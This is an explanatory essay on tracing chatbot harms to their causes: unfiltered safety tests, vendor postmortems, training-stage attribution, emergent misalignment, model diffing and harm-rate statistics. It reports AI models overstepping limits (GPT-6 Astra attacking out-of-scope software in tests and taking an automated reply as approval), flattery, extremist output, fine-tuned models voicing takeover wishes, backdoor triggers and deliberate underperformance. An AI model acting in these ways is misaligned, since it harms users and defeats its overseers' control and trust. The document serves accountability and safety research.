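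Halpern and Pearl's definition is most useful when a backup was available. Suppose that if B had failed to answer the customer's question, the router would have sent it to a reserve model, which would have given the same advice. Under the but-for test, B is not a cause, because the customer would have received that advice anyway. Their definition allows the investigator to hold fixed the fact that the reserve model wrote nothing. Without B's answer, there would then be no harmful reply, so B is an actual cause. Both findings are useful because they show that B wrote the advice the customer followed and that taking B offline would not have protected her.

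Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a measure of responsibility, 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the smallest number of other facts one has to change before the outcome depends on the event. Each of two changes to a model scores 1/2 if either alone was enough to cause the harm and 1 if both were needed, whereas Shapley's formula gives the same scores in both cases.

These definitions apply to one event with nothing left to chance. For a chatbot, that means one run with fixed random numbers, and the investigator doesn't know which random numbers B used on 10 June. She also has to decide which facts to include. If the later filter would have blocked the reply, its absence on 10 June was an actual cause, but so was the absence of a pharmacist checking every answer. Some later versions of the theory rank causes by how far they depart from what is normal, which requires a judgement about what the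 vendor should have done.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Many published safety tests cover only systems without filters. For example, before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested the model on security tasks in a simulated environment, with the classifiers meant to block hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

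The comparison is good evidence that Astra does this more often than the older models when nothing blocks it. AISI also varied the instructions. When it stated that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear wording doesn't explain all of the behaviour. These findings indicate what could happen if the filter failed or an attacker got around it.

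The unfiltered rates do not give the rate for the product that the public uses. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that does not show how often they succeed. Unfiltered rates also don't establish which of two products is safer. If the pharmacy's filter had blocked 48 of B's 50 harmful replies and 5 of A's 10, B's rate would have been 0.4% and A's 1%, although B's rate was higher without the filter. To measure the rate with safeguards, AISI would have to run the same simulations with the classifiers on.

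AISI's test setup may also have contributed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused. The older models never asked, so an automated reply of "no" could change Astra's rate without changing theirs. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and switching the classifiers back on would not remove that uncertainty.

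In its report on an incident during separate tests in July 2026, AISI explained that it disables filters to measure a model's underlying capabilities, and that its test conditions do not reflect how the public gets access to these models. A claimant would therefore be wrong to cite an unfiltered rate as the risk to an ordinary user.

### OpenAI's investigation of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI looked for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery in how it had trained the April 2025 update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. In a longer account on 2 May, it named several changes in the update as possible causes. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that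 the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem is strong, because the problem appeared within days of its release. The evidence that the changes were harmful only in combination is much weaker, and OpenAI called that explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, so one change could have made the model flattering on its own without affecting the scores OpenAI was watching. The combined model also did well on those checks and in a small trial with users, so good results there didn't show that a model wasn't flattering. The most relevant warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

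With three suspected changes, a full set of component swaps would require eight models. Each new combination needs another training run, which takes far more computing than changing a prompt. A smaller experiment would repeat the update three times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure flattery in each resulting model. If removing any one of the three solved the problem, OpenAI's explanation would look right. OpenAI's account doesn't report such an experiment.

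Two of the parts, memory and the system prompt, were easier to test. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Anyone with the model could check this by running the same conversations with and without the memories. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI made an emergency change to the system prompt while keeping the same weights, which was in effect also a component swap. It gave no figures for how well the change worked.

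Outsiders could compare replies saved before, during and after the update, provided they were careful with dates. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, and the rollback began on 28 April and took about 24 hours. On those days, two users could have reached different versions at the same time. Outsiders could not test the explanation, because they had neither the reward signals nor models trained without each change. OpenAI acknowledged that its release notes had said too little about what it changed.

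### xAI's investigation of Grok

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a few lines of instructions, not on the model. According to Engadget, an update to other code at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, including those lines. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the update also caused Grok to refer directly to users' existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

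Grok's false and offensive posts may have had other causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thought Grok's training had probably played a role. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which would make the users part of the explanation.

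The restored lines and the new public line encouraged similar behaviour, so their effects are hard to separate without testing the system with neither, with each alone and with both. If xAI left the public line in place when it removed the restored ones, its result suggests that the public line alone was probably not enough to cause the behaviour. The restored lines might still have caused it only in combination with the public line.

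Outsiders could read the public instructions, but they had only xAI's word for what the other code contained. They could, however, compare the timestamps on Grok's public X posts with the period when the faulty update was running, from 11 pm on 7 July until about 3 pm on 8 July. Similar offensive posts from before that period would point to the public instructions or the model, while posts from during it would fit either explanation. xAI deleted the offensive posts, so anyone making this check would need copies saved by others.

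The repair did little to identify the cause. Engadget reports that xAI removed the deprecated code, refactored the entire system and published a new prompt. If the posts then stopped, any of the three changes could have been the reason.

### Anthropic's investigation of three serving faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in how the company served its models, none of which changed the weights.

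| Fault | Began | Models affected on Anthropic's own API |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 |
| Some replies contained very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in English text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| The software that picks the next token sometimes dropped the most probable one | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

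The routing fault is a real example of two changes that did most of their damage together. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The traffic change would presumably have been harmless without the routing fault, so the fault was necessary for all of the affected requests. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 0.8%, the traffic change was necessary for about 95% of the requests affected in that hour.

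In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had masked, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Someone comparing outputs from before and after the August fix would have blamed the fix, even though it had corrected a real error. Anthropic had to find out what the workaround had been doing, and then replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

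Anthropic confirmed the dropped-token fault on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it undid the change as a precaution. Failure to reproduce the fault is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was unaffected, because the fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. An investigator who replayed a customer's question 500 times on a test server with little traffic might never trigger such a fault.

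Anthropic's own tests had missed the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

Amazon and Google also served these models, and the second and third faults did not affect their platforms. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform. Outsiders could therefore have done a rough component swap by sending the same prompts to Anthropic's API and to Amazon, which ran the same weights on different servers. A difference in the outputs would have been evidence against the weights as the cause. Outsiders also had the dated updates that Anthropic posted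 on its status page while it investigated. On 12 September, Anthropic stated in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified an effect on Opus 3. In its postmortem five days later, it said only that it believed the dropped-token fault could have affected that model.

Users could not tell from any of this whether a particular reply was faulty. Once the router had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the next ones there too, so the faults were concentrated among some users. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. To find out whether a particular harmful reply came from the wrong type of server, an investigator would need Anthropic's routing log.

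### Routine attribution in CARE

Companies can also swap components as part of their daily work. In CARE, the system that Jiang and colleagues describe, the operator of a food-delivery agent has to decide after each confirmed failure whether to retrain the model or repair something else. An attribution stage collects the full conversation, the tool results, the instructions the model had at the time and any recent changes to them. Where feasible, it then replays the case and independently varies the model, the instructions, and the tools or surrounding software.

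Only failures attributed to the model become training data. If the instructions were wrong, their owners revise them, and if a tool failed, engineers repair it. If the evidence doesn't support the judge's verdict that something went wrong, the operator discards the verdict and recalibrates the judge. When replay can't isolate one cause, the case keeps a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label. Without these labels, some tool faults would end up in the training data and teach the model to work around broken tools. Investigators of harms also have reason to allow "unknown" as a finding, because forcing a choice would assign blame without evidence.

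When a case has several errors and the first came from a tool, CARE sends it to the engineers even if the model made mistakes later, because by then the model was working from false information. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but only a replay with the tool repaired would test whether the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

An outside language model makes the attributions, and its mistakes carry over into training. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the attributions are correct. Over five updates, the rate of confirmed failures on a fixed test fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, so Jiang and colleagues do not credit the whole improvement to the weights.

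The paper argues that these software changes don't affect its comparisons with GPT-5.4, because both models ran in the same software and received each change at the same time. That is true only if each change helped both models equally. The pharmacy's filter was also applied to both A and B, but it reduced the difference between them from 8 points to 2.

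## Tracing a behaviour to a stage of training

The tests so far treat the weights as a single component, but B's weights come from at least three rounds of training by two companies. The developer first pretrained a model on a huge collection of text, which taught it language and most of its facts, and then tuned it to follow instructions and be careful with risky questions. This produced version A. The vendor's June fine-tuning was the third round. If the weights are at fault, the investigator still has to find out which stage produced the advice.

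### The effect of a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect by comparing the finished model with one trained in the same way except that the stage was skipped:

effect of stage S = γ(finished model) − γ(model trained with S skipped)

Here γ is any measure of behaviour, such as the harmful-reply rate or the log-probability of one particular reply.

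For the last stage, the investigator already has both models. B without the June fine-tuning is A, so the effect of the fine-tuning is the 8 points she found by replaying the question. The effects of earlier stages are harder to measure. To measure the effect of the developer's tuning, someone would have to apply the vendor's fine-tuning directly to the pretrained model and test the result.

The harmful reply required two behaviours. The chatbot answered the question instead of referring the customer to a pharmacist, and its answer was wrong. If the developer kept a copy of the pretrained model, the investigator can measure the two separately at each stage.

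| Invented rates | Pretrained model | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers instead of referring her to a pharmacist | 90% | 4% | 20% |
| Approves both products, when it answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies overall | 45% | 2% | 10% |

With these figures, A's referrals had mostly hidden a false belief about the cold remedy that dates from pretraining.

Comparing copies from before and after a stage doesn't always give the stage's effect on the finished model. In the table, the developer's tuning lowered the harmful-reply rate by 43 points, from 45% to 2%. But suppose the pretrained model would have a rate of 40% after the vendor's fine-tuning alone. The developer's tuning then lowered B's rate by only 30 points, from 40% to 10%, because the vendor undid part of its effect. So the developer achieved a 43-point reduction in A, of which 30 points still protected customers in June.

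The definition works badly for pretraining as a whole. A model that skipped pretraining couldn't write a sentence, so every reply, harmful or not, would count as an effect of pretraining. It is more useful to ask about part of the pretraining data, such as web pages claiming that the cold remedy contains no paracetamol. The definition allows this because a stage can be any set of training updates. But retraining without those pages could cost as much as the original pretraining.

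### Estimating the effect without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues propose an estimate that avoids retraining, the Accountability Attribution Score (AA-Score). The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the training path: the weights, gradients and settings at every update.
2. For each update in the stage, take the change it made to the weights.
3. Carry that change forward through all the later updates, to estimate how much of it remains in the finished model.
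4. Take the dot product of what remains with the gradient of the measured behaviour. The gradient gives the rate at which the behaviour changes as each weight moves, and the dot product multiplies each weight's remaining change by its rate and adds up the results.
5. Add up the effects of all the updates in the stage.

The third step is necessary because later training reacts to earlier changes. If one update pushes a weight too far, later ones tend to pull it back, and how strongly they do so depends on the curvature of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In the simplest kind of training, the estimate for update *t* is

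τ̂ₜ = ∇γ(θ_K) · M_{K−1} ⋯ M_{t+1} (θ_{t+1} − θ_t), where M_k = I − η_k(H_k + λI)

θ_t stands for the weights before update *t* and θ_K for the finished weights. The learning rate η_k sets the size of update *k*, H_k is the matrix of the loss's curvature, λ is a setting that pulls weights towards zero, and I is the identity matrix. The full version also tracks momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

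Suppose a model has a single weight, the learning rate is 0.1, the curvature is 1 and λ is zero. Each later update then keeps 90% of an earlier change. If an update moved the weight by 0.5 and ten more followed, a change of about 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.17 remains. If the log-probability of the harmful reply rises by 2 for each unit increase in the weight, the update raised it by an estimated 0.35, which makes the reply about 1.4 times as likely. If the curvature were −1, each later update would enlarge the change by 10%, and the original 0.5 would grow to about 1.3.

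The first three steps don't depend on which reply is under investigation, so a developer could do them once and reuse the results for every later complaint.

The estimate assumes that training without the stage would have followed nearly the same path as the real training. Zhang, Du and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

|true effect − estimate| ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛ(K − t₁))

*D* is the total size of the stage's updates, and doubling it quadruples the limit. *K* − *t*₁ is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. η is the largest learning rate, Λ measures how strongly training amplifies small differences, and *L* depends on the curvature of the loss and of the measured behaviour. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential term is about 7 for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end of training and about 22,000 for one that began 5,000 updates before.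 The actual error may be far below the limit, but for early stages the limit is too large to give much assurance.

The AA-Score is therefore most dependable for late stages. The investigator doesn't need it for the last stage if she has A and B, but it could still help her within that stage, for example to find which batches of old conversations led B to answer questions about doses.

### Checks against actual retraining

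Zhang, Du and colleagues tested their estimates by retraining small models with a stage skipped and comparing the estimated and actual effects on each test example. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average correlation between the two was 0.946. DVEmb, an older method that assumes a simpler form of training, reached 0.942. It traces the influence of individual training examples, so the researchers added up the influences of the examples in each stage.

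They then trained models in three stages on harder data.

| Correlation with retraining | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | AA-Score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | AA-Score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays (enlarged hearts) | AA-Score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
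| | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

DVEmb did better only on the first X-ray stage. The CelebA results improve with each stage, as the error limit suggests, but AA-Score's weakest X-ray result is for the last stage. Estimates for stages near the end of training are evidently not always good.

These correlations don't show that the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect. An investigator could therefore use a high correlation to argue that a stage affected one reply more than another, but not that it raised the harmful-reply rate by 8 points.

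In a further experiment, Zhang, Du and colleagues tested more directly whether the score identifies the right stages. In CelebA, blonde hair is correlated with being a woman, so a model can learn to use gender as a shortcut. They divided training into ten stages and scored each for its contribution to this shortcut. As expected from the scores, retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood that measures the shortcut by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

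The method has three limits that matter for an investigation:

- **Size.** The largest model in the tests of running cost had 410 million parameters, and they trained fewer than a million added weights in it. Zhang, Du and colleagues call its use on large commercial models an open question.
- **Records.** The method needs a log of the whole training path. Logging made training the image models take roughly three to six times as long, but added only 10% to 20% to LoRA fine-tuning of language models. The vendor could have afforded to log its own fine-tuning, but its log would reveal nothing about the developer's stages. If nobody kept a log, an investigator might reconstruct the path roughly from saved checkpoints.
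- **Mixed data.** In one test, some training images taught the model to give a chosen wrong label whenever it saw a hidden trigger. The scores clearly identified the batches containing these images when they were concentrated in a few batches, but not when every batch contained some. The pharmacy's old conversations about doses were probably scattered through the training data in the same way. Methods that score individual examples would suit that case better.

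Zhang, Du and colleagues also warn against treating a score as proof that one person or team was at fault, because a stage can reflect earlier decisions about data and infrastructure. A company that controls the logs could also publish only the scores that favour it.

### How fine-tuning weakens or redirects safety training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can accidentally make a model less safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a later finding that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every token.

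*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this loss of refusals from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model's answers on other subjects expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world, while those of a copy trained on secure code did not.

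The size of the effect depended on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, about 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% rate is the better guide to how such a model behaves on questions that weren't selected for their results.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, gave both copies the openings of 240 neutral sentences to complete, and had another model score the completions. One sentence was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person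 with a gun.

The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, each trained twice with different random seeds, only two showed it both times, and each of these had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in only one run. Data that harms one model can therefore appear harmless in another, and repeating the same training with a different seed can change the result.

In most of the affected runs, the model had learned the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of seven, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. On GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

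These remedies worked less well on data closer to the pharmacy case. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became worse on the same sentence test, and early stopping never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task. This is partly because the test asks about safety and harm, which the data taught the models to treat carelessly. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test. If the vendor's old conversations taught B to answer questions about doses directly, that habit was part of the task, and stopping early might just have made the chatbot learn less of everything.

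In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict, before any fine-tuning, which questions a model would later answer harmfully. They used the original model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads text, to measure how similar each test question was to the harmful training data. The closer a question was to that data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

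Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Such measurements could help the vendor choose what to test before a release. They are weaker evidence about a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 questions.

Superficial features of the data also affect measured misalignment. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the harmful examples but changed the format, for instance from conversational advice to computer code, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in reply length largely explained why models seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that measured rates can change substantially when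 a different judge scores the same outputs, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### The harmless-data control

The vendor and the developer are likely to blame each other. The vendor can claim that A's caution was so fragile that any fine-tuning would have destroyed it. The developer can claim that the vendor fine-tuned carelessly, using data that trained the model to answer questions it should have referred to a pharmacist. Comparing A with B cannot settle the dispute, because B would be worse than A in either case.

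The investigator needs a third model, H, made by fine-tuning A on the same amount of harmless data. She gives all three models the customer's question.

| Harmful-reply rate (invented) | A | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any fine-tuning does the damage | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| The vendor's data do the damage | 2% | 3% | 10% |

In the first row, 7 of the 8 extra points appear even with harmless data, which supports the vendor. In the second, 7 of the 8 points depend on what the vendor's data contained, which supports the developer. A result in between would partly support both. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference between the harmful and harmless fine-tunes as emergent misalignment. That definition is sensible for their purpose, but the customer's risk also includes the increase from A to H.

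She has to decide which conversations count as "harmless". Conversations about deliveries and opening hours would test whether fine-tuning itself weakens A's caution, so they are the fairer control for the vendor's claim. Conversations in which staff refer every question about doses to a pharmacist would strengthen that caution and could make H safer than A. They would show what the vendor might have achieved with better data.

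The findings on format and reply length suggest that the harmless conversations should also match the vendor's in layout and typical length. H and B should have the same learning rate and number of training updates too. If H trained for half as long as B, the investigator could mistake the effect of B's longer training for the effect of the vendor's data.

The result can depend on the random seed, so the investigator needs more than one copy of H and could train five, along with five new copies of B. If only one of the new copies of B gives the harmful advice often, the vendor's method is risky but doesn't reliably cause the problem, and the B that reached customers may have been unlucky. Training these copies requires the vendor's data and settings, and the developer's permission to fine-tune A again, but it is far cheaper than repeating the pretraining.

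Even a high rate for H doesn't show that A was unusually fragile, because other developers' models might lose as much caution after the same harmless fine-tuning. The investigator should therefore fine-tune a few comparable models in the same way and compare their final rates as well as the changes. A model that begins very safe can lose more safety than a competitor and still end up safer. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it (*r* = −0.60), although this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

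If A turns out to be fragile, different pretraining data might not have helped. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Tice and colleagues that compared four sets of pretraining data. Models pretrained on each set became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that were least misaligned beforehand.

A low rate for H shows that the vendor's data made the difference, but whether the vendor was careless also depends on what it could have noticed and done. Relevant facts include whether it asked B about doses before release, and whether it could have removed the old conversations about medicines or used a lower learning rate. It may not have been able to stop training early, because some commercial fine-tuning services don't give customers the intermediate versions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, OpenAI's is one of them. Legal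 responsibility for a fine-tuned model may depend on other tests.

### Model diffing

An investigator can use the control model to test a suspicion she already has. She can use model diffing to look for changes she might not think to test, by comparing the two models' internal representations or the probabilities they assign to words.

The basic idea is easiest to see in a model that takes a list of measurements instead of text. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) replace each input with a typical value and record how much the model's score changes. They do this for the old and new versions, then subtract one set of results from the other to find which inputs the new version relies on more. In 45 comparisons, updates that shouldn't matter left the ten most important inputs unchanged, while larger updates could shift the model's reliance considerably. All the models were classical and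 trained on small datasets, so the results apply to something like a hospital's risk calculator rather than a chatbot.

Language models have too many activations (internal numbers) to compare one by one. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as an apology or a mention of cats. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used this method on models with emergent misalignment and found what they called misaligned persona features. According to Li and colleagues, researchers could use these features to steer the misaligned behaviour.

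Some later results are evidence against a single general "misalignment" feature. Li and colleagues found a direction associated with misalignment in the activations of a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a copy of the same model trained instead on bad medical advice, the copy became more misaligned. Directions from models trained on similar kinds of advice closely resembled each other, but those from medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. An investigator shouldn't assume that a published direction will work on B, and should look for one in B itself.

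A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature *i* has a vector *d*ᵢ for each model, and their relative lengths indicate where the feature matters:

*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ in A‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ in A‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ in B‖)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to B. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because they devote their limited capacity to features that both models use all the time. Their version reserves most of the dictionary for features that aren't shared and trains these to predict the difference between the two models' activations.

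They tested it on ten models of one to nine billion parameters with deliberately introduced behaviours. They found features that controlled those behaviours, including a crude, manipulative persona in one misaligned model, a feature for apologies and refusals in another, and a feature for cats in a model that had learned a hidden preference from lists of numbers. B's loss of caution could plausibly appear as a change in a similar refusal feature.

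Differences in the text given to the models can look like differences between the models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and continue training it in three steps: on the original model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Because the first two steps change the data and the model separately, researchers can better judge which features come from the fine-tuning.

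Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid internal activations altogether. They give both models the same ordinary web text and, at each position, list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most:

Δ(*v*) = score of token *v* in B − score of token *v* in A

The tokens that appear most often in these lists indicate what the fine-tuning was about. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, gives higher scores to "cake" even in unrelated text. The models must divide text into the same tokens, but nobody needs access to both sets of weights, because the developer could run A and the vendor could run B on the same text and each share only its scores.

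Diff Mining worked better than an earlier method that compares average activations, especially when the training data also contained unrelated text. This advantage matters because commercial fine-tuning data are often more varied than a set of baking documents. On models with many hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. It missed the rest, so an investigator can't treat an empty result as proof that nothing changed.

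People find such audits difficult too. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams searched for 52 hidden biases, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. They classified only one model correctly.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, asked a language model to describe systematic differences between two models' outputs. This approach did about as well as the more complicated method based on sparse autoencoders and usually gave more general descriptions. The pharmacy's investigator could start by having a language model compare A's and B's answers to a few hundred varied questions, since this needs no access to the weights.

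Whichever method she uses, finding a feature that changed between A and B doesn't prove that it contributed to the harm. To test this, she can suppress the feature in B and replay the customer's question. If the harmful-reply rate falls from 10% to nearly 2% and B still answers other questions normally, the feature is probably part of how the fine-tuning caused the harm. She can also strengthen the feature in A, as Kassem and colleagues do in their procedure. If A then starts giving the advice, the behaviour was already latent in the developer's model, and the vendor's fine-tuning made it more likely to appear.

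## Counting harms by version, and harms that span several versions

Replay and training analysis show how B behaves when an investigator questions it, but not how many customers asked such questions, followed the advice and came to harm. To find that out, the investigator has to count the real-world harms from each version and compare each count with how much people used that version.

### Rates and rate ratios

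A version's harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, or how much people used it. Suppose the pharmacy chain received 13 complaints about dangerous advice from A and 8 about B before the filter.

| Invented figures | Complaints | Conversations | Complaints per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 13 weeks | 13 | 260,000 | 5 |
| B without the filter, 15 days | 8 | 40,000 | 20 |

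A received more complaints, but only because customers used it for longer. The rate ratio, B's rate divided by A's, is 4. To get an approximate 95% interval, the investigator divides and multiplies the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/13 + 1/8)) ≈ 2.4

so the true ratio is plausibly between 1.7 and 9.7. Only the numbers of complaints enter this formula. Another million conversations would not narrow the interval unless they brought more complaints.

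The unit of exposure should match the way the harm happens. Most of the chain's customers ask about opening hours and deliveries, which carry no risk of overdose. If a larger share of customers asked about medicines in June, B's overdose rate per conversation would rise even if B were no worse than A. Conversations about medicines would be a better denominator than all conversations.

If the vendor won't disclose its usage figures, the investigator can still compare the share of each version's complaints that concern a particular harm. Drug regulators do something similar when they don't know how many people took a medicine. If 8 of 40 complaints about B concern dangerous advice, against 13 of 260 about A, the shares are 20% and 5%. The ratio is again 4, but it would also rise if B gave customers fewer reasons to complain about other things.

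### A faulty version live for three days

Rare harms are hard to count even for a very popular product. In spring 2025, when the flattering GPT-4o update was live for a few days, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI. Suppose that one in 10 million users suffers some serious harm each week, that 2% of these harms lead to a report, and that a faulty version doubles the risk for three days. These rates are invented. An ordinary version would then produce

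500 million × (1 / 10 million) × 3/7 ≈ 21 harms

and 2% of 21 is about 0.4 reports. Reports of rare, unconnected events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* reports is e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!, where *μ* is the expected number.

| In three days | Ordinary version | Twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 21 | 43 |
| Expected reports | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Chance of no reports | 65% | 42% |
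| Chance of three or more reports | 1% | 6% |

An ordinary version would produce two or more reports about 7% of the time, so an analyst who wants a false alarm rate below 5% has to wait for three reports. That rule would miss the doubling 94% of the time, even though about 21 extra people came to harm. A version would have to be ten times as harmful as usual for the rule to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

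If the faulty version ran for ten weeks, the analyst would expect 20 reports instead of 10 and would detect the doubling about 84% of the time. Better reporting would help much more, because if every harm were reported, even three days would almost always be enough. A company can get closer to complete reporting by grading a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints, although this finds harmful replies rather than injuries.

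### Trends and staggered rollouts

A simple before-and-after comparison ignores changes that were already under way. An interrupted time series estimates the trend before an update, extends it, and measures how far the later figures depart from it:

rate in month *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD*

In this model, *a* is the starting level, *b* is the monthly trend, *D* is 0 before the update and 1 after it, and *c* is the jump. Suppose A's complaint rate per 100,000 conversations was 4 in March, 5 in April and 6 in May. Continuing that trend gives 7 for June. If B's rate in June is 20, the jump is 13 and the rate ratio is about 2.9, rather than the 4 found by comparing B with A's average of 5.

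This method assumes that the trend would have continued without the update and that nothing else affected the rate at the same time. If the chain started a promotion on cold remedies in June, the method would wrongly attribute the promotion's effect to B. Three months are also too few to establish a trend, particularly with only 13 complaints.

A staggered rollout provides a comparison group. If the vendor had switched customers in the north to B on 2 June and customers in the south on 16 June, the southern customers would have been the comparison group between those dates.

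| Complaints per 100,000 conversations | May | 2–15 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (switches to B) | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| South (still on A) | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +12 |

The south's rise of 3 can't come from B, so the investigator subtracts it. If the promotion ran nationwide, the subtraction would remove its effect too. The method assumes that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without B (the parallel-trends assumption). She can check whether their changes matched from March to May, but they could still have diverged in June, for example if only the north had a bad pollen season.

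The comparison also stops working on 16 June, when the south switches to B. An analysis that includes later data may use the north, which already has B, as the control for the south. If B's effect grows over time, this can make a harmful update look harmless.

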